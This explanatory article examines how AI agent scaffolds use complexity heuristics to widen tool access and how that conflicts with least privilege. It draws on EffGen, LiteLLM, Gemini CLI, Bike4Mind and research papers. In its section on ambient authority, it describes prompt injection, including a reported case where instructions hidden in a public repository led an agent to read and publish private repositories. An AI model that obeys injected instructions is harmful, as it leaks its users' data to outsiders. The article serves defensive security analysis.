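# Least privilege in AI agents that widen tool access when a task looks complex

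## What tool access means for an AI agent, and what least privilege requires

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or opening a support ticket. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, offers it tools, runs the ones it calls and returns the results. A tool is a named operation with a set of inputs, such as a database query, a web search or a command on a computer. An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen through its tools and the passwords, keys and tokens those tools use.

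Some scaffolds set a model's authority after estimating how complex a request is. If the estimate is high, they give the model more tools or pass the request to a more powerful agent. The rule or classifier that makes the estimate is called a complexity heuristic, and adding tools or authority is called widening. Widening is in tension with least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security, which says that a program should hold only the authority its current job needs. The degree of tension depends on what authority a model gains when it is given a tool.

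### The tool-call loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a fixed cycle between model and scaffold. The scaffold sends the model the user's message and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs. If the model needs a tool, its reply contains a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The scaffold extracts the name and arguments, runs the operation, and sends the whole conversation back with the result attached. The model may then call another tool, and the cycle repeats until it replies without a tool call. For example, a model asked to summarise a software project's open issues (bug reports and requests) might call one tool to list them and another to fetch the text of each, then write its summary.

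The model never runs anything itself. It receives a tool's definition and whatever the tool returns, but never the tool's code. Ordinary code carries out every action the agent takes, and that code can refuse to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that after the model proposes a call, the system around it must still establish whose authority is in use, decide whether the call is permitted, enforce that decision and keep a record.

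Most often, the operator of the scaffold writes and runs the code that carries out a tool call. For a few tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers. Several of these operations may finish before the operator's application receives any response, so the operator's loop cannot check them one by one. Other tools come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a scaffold requests a server's list of tools, shows it to the model and forwards the model's calls. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

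### What the model sees, what runs, and what the credentials permit

Saying that an agent "has" a tool can mean any of three things: the tool's definition is shown to the model, as part of the visible tool set; the scaffold or tool server will execute a call to it; or the credential attached to the call has the permissions that the receiving service requires to carry it out. The three often differ, and restricting one does not restrict the others.

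The MCP specification separates listing tools from controlling access to them. A server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, but it must also validate inputs and implement proper access controls, whatever the list contains. A short list makes an unwanted call less likely, but a separate check still has to refuse the call if the agent makes it. Microsoft (2026) likewise advises in its guidance on least privilege for agents that each downstream service should re-check roles and scope on every call, because any service that trusts the scaffold to have done so becomes the weakest point in the system.

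Both kinds of mismatch can occur with the MCP server run by GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users connect to it with a personal access token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. According to GitHub (2026), the server checks the permissions of a "classic" token at startup and hides the tools that need more. With the newer fine-grained tokens, it shows every tool and leaves GitHub's programming interface to enforce the permissions, so a model may call an editing tool it can see and have the call refused. The opposite mismatch arises when an operator narrows the list of tools by hand. A sample configuration from GitHub (2025) exposes only two tools, one that gets the contents of files and one that reads issues. The agent cannot write through these tools, but the token behind them may still permit writing, and any other tool or server that holds the same token can use all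 of its permissions.

GitHub says it hides tools to reduce clutter and failed calls. Tool definitions also take up room in the context window, the limited text a model can process at once. GitHub merged its project-management tools and cut their definitions by around 23,000 tokens, or half. Tool lists are therefore often kept short for efficiency, and an operator who treats a short list as a security boundary is relying on it for a purpose it wasn't designed to serve.

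*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) offers a more exact measure, which counts pairs of one operation and one resource. It defines an agent's effective authority at a given moment as all the pairs the agent could carry out, whether through its own calls or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Reading issues in one repository (a project's store of code and records) is one pair, and reading issues in another repository is a second. By this definition, the number of tools is a poor measure of authority, because a single tool with a broad token can cover hundreds of pairs, while forty tools with a narrow token might cover a handful.

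### Least privilege at five levels

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave least privilege its standard form in 1975, writing that every program and every user of a system should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They had accidents and errors in mind as much as attacks. A program with few privileges can do little damage when it fails, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

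Few organisations follow least privilege. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% were over-privileged. These excess permissions persist because their holders mostly never use them, so nobody notices them.

An agent differs from other holders of access because it chooses its actions as it goes. Surapani and colleagues consider least privilege both more important and harder to achieve for agents, because an agent's value lies in flexible execution, which tempts developers to grant broad tools and credentials at the start. They distinguish five levels at which least privilege has to hold, which the table illustrates with the task of summarising one repository's issues.

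| Level | What it limits | In the issue-summary task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model sees | Tools that read issues, and none that edit |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool selected | No fetching of source code in order to list issues |
| Arguments | The object, recipient, path, amount or content of a call | The named repository and no other |
| Returned data | How much of the output reaches the model | The text of the issues, with sensitive fields removed |
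| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A helper that condenses one long issue gets no power to write |

A scaffold that only adds or withholds tools controls the agent's tool inventory. Surapani and colleagues regard inventory control alone as weak, because each remaining tool keeps its full power and nothing checks the arguments of a permitted call. In the example, a model restricted to issue-reading tools could still read issues in the wrong repository.

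It is also not enough to set the right permissions for each tool separately. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk by itself, but together they let the agent correlate data and take actions that no one authorized as a whole. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues write that an assistant that can read a calendar, a location history and a contact list may infer a relationship that none of the three discloses. How to state a limit on such combinations is still an open problem, which they count among the main gaps in current designs.

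### Ambient authority and prompt injection

Authority is ambient when a program can use it for any action it attempts because the credential is available in its environment. The program does not have to identify which permission it is relying on or which task justifies the action. Access tokens usually work this way. Surapani and colleagues observe that a permission to send email does not specify the recipient, the limits on content or the task for which the user wanted an email sent.

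Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server. The user signs in with a classic token that carries the general repository permission, which gives the agent roughly 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository.

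An agent given forty tools for a task that requires two already has far more access than it needs, and the reach of its token adds to the excess. In a later example from Parkinson and colleagues, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Even if the scaffold hid every tool except the two the task requires, the classic token would still let those two work in all 50 repositories, 49 more than the user asked about.

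Excess access matters because tool results enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and many contain untrusted text, meaning content that someone other than the user or operator could have written, such as web pages, emails, files and issues filed by strangers. Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in untrusted text, which a model may then follow as if its user had given them. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a way around authorization, because an outsider with no access to the user's private repositories can end up directing an agent that has it. Security engineers call a program misled in this way a confused deputy. Parkinson and colleagues recount a report from May 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They note that a fine-grained token with read access to only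 the public repository would have prevented this.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to solve the problem by training the model to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results. Agents are useful partly because they adjust to what they find. An agent summarising one issue may discover that it depends on another and sensibly cover both, and a tool's documentation is itself outside text that is supposed to change the agent's behaviour. A welcome adjustment differs from an injection in where the prompting text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have no dependable record of where text came from. Training does lower the rate at which models propose unauthorized actions, as Surapani and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't guarantee that they never will. Christodorescu and colleagues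 point out that a safeguard that is right 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the remaining 1%. The agent's authority determines how much harm a successful attack can do.

### Why agents usually receive more than a task needs

One reason people use a broad token, even if a narrow one would have stopped the leak, is that the agent's next task may need different access. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the user who wanted a summary then asks for a fix to a failing build, which requires writing code, and the request after that may concern another repository. A single permission set that covers everything the agent might do will often exceed what any particular task requires.

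The other part is that nobody can write the narrower policy in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. On Android, the operating system's developers define a list of permissions, and an app's developer picks from it. This works because an app generally does a fixed set of things, which its developer knows, and analysts can inspect the code to see whether it needs the permissions it requests. An agent has no such developer and no fixed code, only a task in ordinary language that may change halfway through. Their example is a browser agent whose user asks it to go to a particular issue on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and comment that the work is finished. The right policy, which no one could have written before the user typed the request, would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would deny it everything else on GitLab and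 in the user's browser session.

Software might derive the policy from the request, but requests are often vague, and the context that would clarify them may already contain untrusted text. When the same user next asks for a summary of the issue, the scaffold can wipe the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. It can instead revise the policy while untrusted text is in the context, but Christodorescu and colleagues leave how to do this safely as a research problem.

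Teams often grant broad access because it is easier. In a typical case Microsoft describes, a team gives an agent a broad read role because its first use seems to require only reading. When the workflow grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it intended and moves on. Starting with narrow access and asking the user to approve each extension has a drawback too. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that approval did little to filter requests.

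A fixed grant wide enough for all tasks is too wide for most of them, and a narrow one produces permission prompts that people approve without much thought. Authority that changes with the task could avoid both problems if there were a reliable way to decide when it should grow. An agent can use a complexity heuristic to make that decision when a request arrives, without needing someone to write a policy or interrupting the user. But the heuristic measures how hard a task looks, which may not match the access it requires. Summarizing a thousand tangled issues is hard but requires no write permission, while deleting a repository may take a single call.

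## How software scores a request as simple or complex

A complexity heuristic estimates the difficulty of a request in ordinary language before any work begins. Some developers use fixed rules about the words in the request, which run almost instantly, and others ask a small language model. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes EffGen, an open-source framework for running agents on small language models. The paper includes the weights and word lists for the framework's rule-based scorer, so a reader can work through it by hand. It covers version 0.2.10, from May 2026. The effGen package page lists version 1.3.0 in October, so current releases may score requests differently.

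### EffGen's five factors

EffGen gives each request a score between 0 and 10, using a weighted sum of five factors that each run up to 10:

score = 0.15 × length + 0.25 × requirements + 0.20 × domains + 0.20 × tool types + 0.20 × reasoning depth

| Factor | How EffGen reads it from the request |
|---|---|
| Length | 2 points for fewer than 20 words, 4 for 20 to 49, 6 for 50 to 99, 8 for 100 to 199, and 10 for 200 or more |
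| Requirements | Counts question marks, semicolons, bullets, numbered items and the word "and"; takes the total as at least one; gives 2 points for each, up to 10 |
| Domains | 2.5 points for each of eight subject areas (technical, research, business, creative, data, scientific, legal, financial) with a keyword in the request, up to 10 |
| Tool types | 2.5 points for each of eight kinds of tool (web search, code, calculator, files, programming interfaces, databases, images, video) with a keyword in the request, up to 10 |
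| Reasoning depth | 3 points for words such as "list" or "show", 5 for "explain", 7 for "compare" or "analyze", 9 for "design" or "synthesize"; the highest match wins, and a request with no match gets 5 |

EffGen's scorer counts domain keywords even when they appear inside longer words, so "database" also counts as a match for "data". It doesn't call a language model, and it takes about 29 microseconds per request. If the score is 7.0 or higher, EffGen splits the work among several agents; otherwise, a single agent handles the request.

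Srivastava and colleagues chose the weights by trying 125 combinations on 500 hand-labelled tasks and keeping the one that made the fewest routing errors. They gave the requirement count the largest weight because it was the most reliable sign that a task has several parts. They gave length the smallest because a long request is not always hard. The exact weights made little difference. Setting all five to 0.20 lowered the average accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) by only 1.2 percentage points.

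The threshold matters more. At a threshold of 7.0, EffGen sent 38% of tasks to several agents and the success rate was 68.2%. Raising it to 9.0 cut those figures to 18% and 59.5%. Lowering it to 5.0 increased the share of tasks sent to several agents to 62% and the average time per task from 5.8 to 8.4 seconds, and slightly reduced accuracy.

All of this tuning aimed to match the judgments of human annotators, who had marked which tasks several agents would handle better than one. The scorer agreed with them on about 95% of a separate set of 1,000 requests. The annotators were judging how to organise the work and were not asked which requests could do damage.

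### Two requests worked through

Suppose a developer types "Delete the staging database." A staging database is a copy that programmers use for testing before they release a change, so losing it is usually a nuisance and no more. A manager at the same company types a longer request that changes nothing:

> Read the four quarterly sales reports and compare their findings on revenue, staffing and customer complaints. For each quarter, explain what changed and why. Where two reports disagree, quote both passages and tell me which one the survey data supports. Finish with a short overview for the board. Don't edit or move anything.

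The first request has four words and the second has 60. EffGen's published rules score them as follows.

| Factor (weight) | Delete the database | Weighted | Compare the reports | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (0.15) | 4 words: 2.0 | 0.30 | 60 words: 6.0 | 0.90 |
| Requirements (0.25) | Minimum of one: 2.0 | 0.50 | "And" five times: 10.0 | 2.50 |
| Domains (0.20) | Data: 2.5 | 0.50 | Business, research, data, scientific: 10.0 | 2.00 |
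| Tool types (0.20) | Database: 2.5 | 0.50 | Files: 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning depth (0.20) | No keyword: 5.0 | 1.00 | "Compare": 7.0 | 1.40 |
| Total | | 2.80 | | 7.30 |

The comparison passes the threshold, while the deletion falls far below it. The word "delete" doesn't affect the score because it is in none of the keyword lists. "Describe the staging database" also scores 2.80, since "describe" adds the same five points as having no keyword. "Delete the production database" gets the same score, though it would destroy the live copy that customers depend on.

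Many of the most destructive requests take fewer than 20 words, and a request that short cannot reach the threshold unless it contains several of the marks that EffGen counts as requirements. With no more than one such mark, it scores at most 6.60, even if it matches every keyword list: 0.30 for length, 0.50 for requirements, 2.00 each for domains and tools, and 1.80 for reasoning.

The last 12 words of the manager's request tell the agent to leave the reports alone. This narrows the job, but the added words push the request's score over the threshold. Without them, the request has 48 words and four uses of "and", so length contributes 0.60, requirements contribute 2.00, and the total drops to 6.50.

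Small differences in scoring can also change where a borderline request is sent. Srivastava and colleagues give an example request to research and compare machine-learning frameworks a score of 7.2, which sends it to several agents. They count 35 words and assign 6 points for length, but their own brackets assign 4 points to a request that long. Correcting this lowers the total to 6.9, which would send the request to a single agent.

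### Complexity and potential harm

The harm an action can do depends on the operation, its target, whether anyone can undo it, and what the agent's credentials let it access. EffGen's five factors measure none of these. The scorer's only input is the text of the request, so an agent with only a calculator and an agent with an administrator's password get the same score for the same request.

Parkinson and colleagues measure authority by counting pairs of one operation and one resource. The developer's request needs one pair, deletion on one database, which is the most dangerous pair in either request. The manager's request needs a handful of pairs, all read-only. If a scaffold granted extra tools whenever the complexity score reached 7.0, the manager's agent would receive tools it didn't need. The developer's agent would keep its default tools, and if one of those could delete a database,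 the low score would not trigger a check before the deletion.

The tool factor comes closest to estimating the access a task requires, and for some requests the estimate is sensible. A person who mentions a spreadsheet and a web search probably needs a file tool and a search tool. But the factor counts kinds of tool without separating reading from changing data, the distinction that matters most for least privilege. EffGen's list for files includes both "read" and "write", and its list for databases includes both "select", which retrieves records, and "update", which alters them. A request to read a file therefore earns the same 2.5 points as a request to overwrite it. The factor also makes up only a fifth of the score, so the number of times "and" appears in a request can easily outweigh it.

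Some tasks are both hard and risky, such as moving a company's records to a new system. A complexity score would probably flag a request to do this, but only because of the request's length and vocabulary, so the same migration requested in six words would get a low score.

### Tiers in LiteLLM and a model-based classifier in Gemini CLI

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that sits between an application and models from many companies. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing* documents a complexity router that scores seven features of a request. Words associated with code, such as "function", "api" and "database", have a weight of 0.30. Phrases that call for reasoning, such as "step by step", and technical terms, such as "encryption", have weights of 0.25 each, and length has a weight of 0.10. The other three features are simple phrases such as "what is" (0.05), numbered or ordered steps (0.03) and multiple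 question marks (0.02).

The total places the request in one of four tiers: simple below 0.15, medium below 0.35, complex below 0.60, and reasoning at 0.60 or above. Two or more reasoning phrases put a request in the reasoning tier, whatever the total. Some features can lower the score. According to a guide from WiLine, a short prompt scores −1.0 for length, and "what is" scores −1.0 as a simple phrase. A sample log entry from LiteLLM is consistent with this. In it, a seven-token question containing "what is" totals −0.150, with −0.10 for length and −0.05 for the phrase.

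LiteLLM's scorer, like EffGen's, works from vocabulary and makes no model call. EffGen gives its largest weight to the number of parts in a request, while LiteLLM gives more than half of its weight to code words and technical terms. The word "database" raises a request's score in both, whether the user wants to view the database or delete it. A higher tier in LiteLLM normally means a stronger model or more reasoning effort, as the setups in its *Recommended Configurations* show, and leaves the tools unchanged.

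By default, LiteLLM uses rules to score the user's latest message together with the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives the model. The rules ignore the results of tool calls. Operators can replace the rules with a language model that also reads up to three earlier messages from the user, so it can rate a follow-up such as "now do the same for the streaming path" by what the user is asking for.

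A classifier can underrate a short message that starts a complex task. LiteLLM describes an assistant that presents a complex plan and asks whether to carry it out, and a user who answers "yes". If the classifier sees only the user's messages, it rates the word "yes" and the router picks the cheapest tier. An optional setting also gives the classifier the assistant's replies. When a router chooses between models, this mistake leads to a weaker answer. If a system used the same estimate to set tool access, a one-word approval could start a long series of actions that the score did not reflect.

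LiteLLM also lets operators supply their own code to choose the tier. For example, the code can look up the caller's team and choose a tier without considering the wording of the request.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, uses a language model as a classifier to estimate how complex a request is. Its recommended Auto setting chooses a model based on the complexity of the task, which Google describes as a way to balance speed and performance. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash is now available in Gemini CLI*, the setting reserves the stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, for highly complex reasoning. Users who name a model themselves bypass the classifier, as shown by the order of precedence in Gemini CLI's *Model routing*.

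The classifier can run in the cloud or, as an experimental option, on the user's own computer. Gemini CLI's *gemini gemma* describes the local version, in which Gemma 3 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, labels each request "simple" or "complex" in roughly 100 milliseconds. That is more than 3,000 times as long as EffGen's rules take. The program sends simple requests, such as reading a file, to the faster Flash model, and complex ones, such as discussing software architecture, to Pro. If the local classifier is down, the cloud classifier takes over without telling the user.

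Gemini CLI uses a language model to classify requests only as simple or complex. The model reads whole sentences, so it could in principle tell "delete" from "describe", but it can correctly label a deletion that takes one command as simple. Replacing word lists with a model may improve the estimate of difficulty, but the label still doesn't show whether a request deletes anything.

| Scorer | Method | Result | Main aim |
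|---|---|---|---|
| EffGen | Five factors read from words and punctuation | Score from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 7.0 | Higher accuracy and less wasted computation |
| LiteLLM (default) | Seven weighted features of the text | One of four tiers | Lower cost at similar quality |
| Gemini CLI (local) | Small language model | "Simple" or "complex" | Lower cost, with a balance of speed and performance |

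### What the evaluations measured

Complexity routing improved EffGen's accuracy, and it helped larger models more. Srivastava and colleagues tested the framework on 13 benchmarks using Qwen2.5 models, with and without complexity routing. Without it, average accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.2 points at 7 billion and 7.9 points at 32 billion. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, losing 2.1 points at 1 billion parameters and 7.3 at 27 billion. The researchers attribute this to large models wasting capacity on simple tasks unless requests are routed properly. Part of the gain overlaps with gains from EffGen's other components, because the losses from removing each of its four main components separately add up to more than the loss from removing all four together.

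A further experiment measured the value of scoring requests in advance by comparing EffGen with a reactive router, which always starts with one agent and brings in several only if the first attempt fails or takes too many steps. On 1,000 requests with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EffGen wasted 23% less computation. Wasted computation here means only the model calls and tool runs spent on tasks that a router had first assigned badly, so the saving in total computation is smaller.

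The EffGen paper attributes the saving mainly to two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions often require several tools, and SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. EffGen gives GAIA questions an average score of 8.9 and sends 92% of them to several agents. SimpleQA questions average 2.1, and EffGen starts all of them with a single agent, exactly as the reactive router does, so it is hard to see how scoring in advance could avoid many failed first attempts on that benchmark.

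The two routers' success rates were statistically indistinguishable. For this model, predicting difficulty saved computation but solved no more tasks than starting small and expanding only after a failure. This matters for least privilege because the usual argument for widening access at the start is that the agent will otherwise fail. The experiment varied the number of agents, not their permissions, so it can't show whether the same holds for tools, but it doesn't support the idea that a system must predict difficulty first in order to succeed.

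LiteLLM's evaluations focus on cost. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports a 74.5% lower cost at 87.3% of the quality of a leading model, on 8,399 graded queries. In a production system that handled 272,876 requests over four months, the saving was 51.1%, or $12,249. Both results come from the rule-based scorer and depend heavily on which models an operator assigns to the tiers. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, both configurations of the complexity router sent most prompts to a middle tier that performed poorly. Gemini CLI's documentation claims that its local classifier costs less than the hosted one, with similar routing speed and quality.

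None of these evaluations measured security. EffGen's 13 benchmarks test whether the agent gets the right answer in mathematics, code, retrieval, memory and tasks that combine several tools. An agent with far more access than it needed would score as well as one that used the minimum, provided both answered correctly. The results LiteLLM lists cover cost, speed, solved tasks and answer quality. EffGen has separate protections, including a prompt injection filter, lists that allow or forbid individual tools, and a sandbox that isolates the code an agent runs. An operator can configure these independently of the complexity score, but the routing experiments did not test whether they limit the damage when the score is wrong.

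## What a high complexity score switches on

A complexity score widens an agent's authority only if other code reads it and responds by adding tools or choosing an agent that already has more of them. Often that code just switches to a different model, as in LiteLLM and Gemini CLI. *Your FAQ bot doesn't need a PhD*, from the search software company Elastic, describes another such router, which sends routine support questions to Mistral Small and questions whose answers combine several sources to the more expensive Claude Sonnet. Published systems in which the score changes what an agent can do are harder to find.

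### Bike4Mind's agent executor

Bike4Mind is a workspace where people chat with models from several companies, search their own documents and run agents. Bike4Mind's *Chat Routing & ReAct Mode* describes two paths for a message. By default, the model replies in ordinary chat. The other path is an agent executor, which runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. For each message, a classifier assigns a label of simple, contextual or complex, and a routing function then applies the first of six rules that fits:

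1. If the user has forced agent mode, or a second classifier has upgraded the message, the executor handles it.
2. If the user has turned on the Agents toggle and mentions an agent configured for such runs, the executor handles it.
3. If the Agents toggle is off, the message goes to ordinary chat.
4. If the message contains the literal text "@agent", the executor handles it.
5. If the label is complex and the user has set a control called Smart Routing to automatic, the executor handles it.
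6. Any other message goes to ordinary chat.

The fifth rule is a complexity heuristic that changes what handles a request, and it applies only to users who have opted in. The Agents toggle is off by default. The Smart Routing control appears only when Agent Mode, a beta feature, is active, and an administrator can remove Agent Mode for a whole organisation. With Smart Routing off, a complex message stays in ordinary chat unless the user asks for an agent.

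The automatic setting also runs the second classifier, which predicts whether borderline messages labelled contextual merit an agent. An upgrade from this classifier counts as a forced choice, so it takes effect at the first rule, before the function checks the Agents toggle. Judging by the order of the rules, an upgraded borderline message would still reach the executor with the toggle off, although a complex message would not. If a user dismisses an automatically routed reply, the second classifier is paused for the rest of the session.

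Ordinary chat already has many tools, so the move to the executor is a smaller step than it may sound. According to Bike4Mind's *Smart Tools*, the model in a chat can search the web, edit files and publish blog posts. If the user has connected an Atlassian account, it can also create and update tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work.

The only executor tool that Bike4Mind names is `delegate_to_agent`, which hands part of a task to another agent. It can start any agent in the user's or the organisation's store, and some of these run in the background. Each stored agent can have its own list of allowed tools. If a child agent runs with tools that its parent lacks, adding `delegate_to_agent` gives the parent indirect use of all of them.

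Bike4Mind doesn't publish a full list of the executor's tools, so readers can't tell from the documentation how much authority the fifth rule adds. When a user mentions a configured agent, the executor can use the tools on that agent's allowed list, or every tool if the list is empty. A message that reaches the fifth rule mentions no such agent, because the second rule would have caught it. The routing documentation gives no default tool list for this case.

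The user's "Only tools I pick" setting also stops applying when the router sends a task to the executor. In ordinary chat, the setting prevents the assistant from adding a tool when a message looks like it needs one, for example to search the user's files or draft a blog post. Bike4Mind warns that the setting does not yet cover agent runs, which select their tools separately.

Complexity can also be a reason for more supervision. Bike4Mind's *AI Agent Architecture*, a separate overview, lists complex multi-step decisions, high risk and actions that require permission among the triggers for handing a task to a human. That design scores complexity, risk and permission separately, each from 0 to 1, so a short request to delete something could score low on complexity but high on risk and permission.

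### A2FM and BoundaryRouter

Two research systems choose between answering with a model alone and answering with tools. *A2FM* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a single 32-billion-parameter model that picks one of three modes for each question. In instant mode it answers directly. In reasoning mode it first works through the problem in text. In agentic mode it can search the web, open pages and run Python code in a sandbox. The model writes the mode's name as a label, then continues in that mode.

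An overview diagram of A2FM separates whether a task needs external tools from how complex its reasoning is. The model instantly answers a question about the length of the equator, reasons through a logic puzzle about which box contains a diamond, and searches for an answer that depends on reports from the US Geological Survey. The puzzle may well be the hardest of these tasks, but it requires no tool access. A single complexity score such as EffGen's loses this distinction, because signs of tool use and hard reasoning add to the same total.

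A2FM learns when to use each mode from a reward, a number that training pushes the model to increase. Chen and colleagues first run every training question several times in each mode. If instant mode answers a question often enough, the question counts as easy, and the model earns less for choosing either of the other modes. They wanted to save money. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, a correct answer cost $0.00487 on average, 33.5% less than when they forced the model to use agentic mode throughout.

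The reward discourages needless tool use on easy questions but does less to discourage it on hard ones, where no penalty applies. It never penalizes tool use more heavily than reasoning without tools. A model that searched the web to solve the diamond puzzle would lose no reward if its answer was right. The reward drops to zero if the model calls a tool in instant mode, which makes such calls unlikely but still possible.

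*Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes BoundaryRouter, which sends each question to a plain language model or to a full agent with tools. The researchers first ran both systems on 87 questions and stored the answers and response times, without marking which answers were correct. For each new question, BoundaryRouter retrieves similar ones from this store. A routing model compares them using a fixed rubric and predicts which system will do better, based partly on how each has behaved before. BoundaryRouter took 60.6% less time than using the agent for everything and performed 28.6% better than the plain model alone.

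Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, RouteBench, that defines the correct choice of system for each question. If only one system answers correctly, that system is the correct choice, and if both do, the faster one is. If both fail, the correct choice is the agent, because the researchers expect its multi-step reasoning to make it more likely to recover. A router can therefore score points for sending questions to an agent whose tools did not help. For factual questions, this wastes some time. If the agent could also send email or change records, the same rule would give the most authority to a system that had already failed at the task.

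### EffGen's extra agents and the tools they share

When a task's complexity score is high, EffGen splits the task among several agents but doesn't change the set of available tools. In Srivastava and colleagues' pseudocode, a request that scores below the threshold goes to one agent with the whole tool registry, the list of tools that the framework can call. If the score is above the threshold, EffGen divides the request into subtasks, gives each one the same registry, and runs them in parallel, in sequence or in a mixture of the two.

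The registry can be large, since EffGen comes with 66 built-in tools, including a calculator, web search, a command shell and tools for sending messages to other services. By Parkinson and colleagues' count of operations and resources, a request with a score of 9 has no more authority behind it than one with a score of 2, but more agents hold that authority.

Splitting a task would be a natural time to reduce access. If the request is to read four sales reports and write an overview, the agents that read the reports would not need a shell or any tool that writes. Surapani and colleagues list delegation as one of the levels at which least privilege has to hold, but EffGen's published algorithm does not narrow the registry for each subtask.

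Some coding agents have no score and let the main model judge complexity. In a small open-source agent developed by 1024xengineer, the main agent decides when to delegate based on the task's complexity, according to the documentation. Anthropic lists complex reasoning and several dependent steps among the criteria for using one of the subagents in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code also has a catch-all subagent, with every tool available to subagents, for tasks that suit no specialised agent. An easy task can therefore reach the subagent with the widest access because it is unusual.

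### Tools that a person or a classifier selects

In many products, the user decides when an agent gets more tools. marimo is a notebook program for writing and running Python code. According to marimo's *AI tools*, the chat panel's mode determines which notebook tools are available. Manual mode has none, Ask mode has tools that inspect the notebook without changing it, and Agent mode adds editing tools. *How Agent Mode Works* describes agent mode in Continue, a coding assistant, as ordinary chat with tools included in each request.

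H2O.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, asks its users to judge complexity themselves. Its guide *Agent tools* advises them to switch the agent on for multi-step workflows, code execution, file processing or current information, and to stay in chat mode for simple questions. Users make much the same judgment as a complexity heuristic would, but they know it has been made and can consider what the agent will be able to access.

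A classifier can also select individual tools without rating difficulty. TomTom's *How the Agent Toolkit works* describes a toolkit for agents that work with maps, where a classifier picks the tools for each conversation turn. The classifier can also limit what a tool may work on, such as restricting an analysis tool to places and routes. The application receives a report of each choice, or an empty result if the classifier "failed open", which in security means that a failed check lets things through. The classifier never receives the system prompt, so an instruction there cannot make a tool available.

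### Tools that arrive during a run

Microsoft's *Controlling tool availability* describes how an agent built with its Agent Framework can start with a few tools and gain or lose others as it works. The feature is experimental and available only in Python. It supports two patterns, which differ in what triggers a change in the agent's tools.

In the first pattern, the developer gives the model a loader, a tool whose only job is to add other tools. Microsoft's sample agent starts with just a loader for mathematics, and calling it adds one tool for factorials and another for Fibonacci numbers. Microsoft recommends this because a short initial list costs less and helps the model choose the right tool. The model can gain only the tools that the developer put behind the loader, but nothing in the sample checks whether the task calls for them, and the loader runs without the user's approval. The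 lack of checks hardly matters for factorials but would matter if the loader added a tool that deletes files.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a related feature in Code Mode, where the model writes a program that calls its tools. According to Cloudflare, the model can search the available connectors and request details only for the methods it needs.

In Microsoft's second pattern, an earlier result makes a new tool available. The sample agent starts with a tool that fetches a record. When that tool runs, its code adds a second tool that updates records, so the model cannot update any record until it has fetched one. This controls only the order of the calls. The sample's update tool accepts any record's identifier, so fetching one record also lets the model update others. Microsoft provides a separate technique that can prevent this. Code that runs before each call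 can compare the identifiers of the fetched record and the record to be updated, refuse the update if they differ, and tell the model why.

A change to the tool list takes effect at the next step of the loop. If the model has already requested several calls at once, all of them run first, so removing a tool does not cancel a call in progress. Each new run starts from the original list, so in a conversation the update tool disappears again at every turn. The reset changes which tools the model sees but doesn't revoke the credentials behind them.

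Agents that act by writing code cannot use this feature. Such an agent sees a single tool for running code instead of a separate definition for each operation, and trying to add tools from inside its sandbox causes an error. The developer can change its tools only between runs, so they must decide what the code may call before each run starts.

### How coding agents admit tools

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. The agents have anywhere from one tool to dozens. Mini-SWE-Agent, whose scaffold is about 100 lines long, gives the model only a command shell. Claude Code has 43 tools and loads some of them only later in a session.

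The short list still carries wide authority, since Mini-SWE-Agent's shell can run any command the user's account permits. Barbaste and colleagues list limits on cost and on the number of steps as its safety controls. A hard task does not always require a long list of tools. Barbaste and colleagues note that Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size, though the tests used different models at different times.

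According to the study, Gemini CLI's router uses three classifiers and the current approval mode, but it only chooses among Google's models. OpenHands, an open-source agent in the study, also has routers that select a model.

Switching models may still change the tools an agent offers. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, downloads settings for each model from a catalogue on OpenAI's servers. The settings include the prompt, the levels of reasoning effort and how the agent offers tools to the model, and OpenAI can revise them without users installing an update. A complexity router that chose among models configured this way could change the tools too, even though it was designed only to pick a model.

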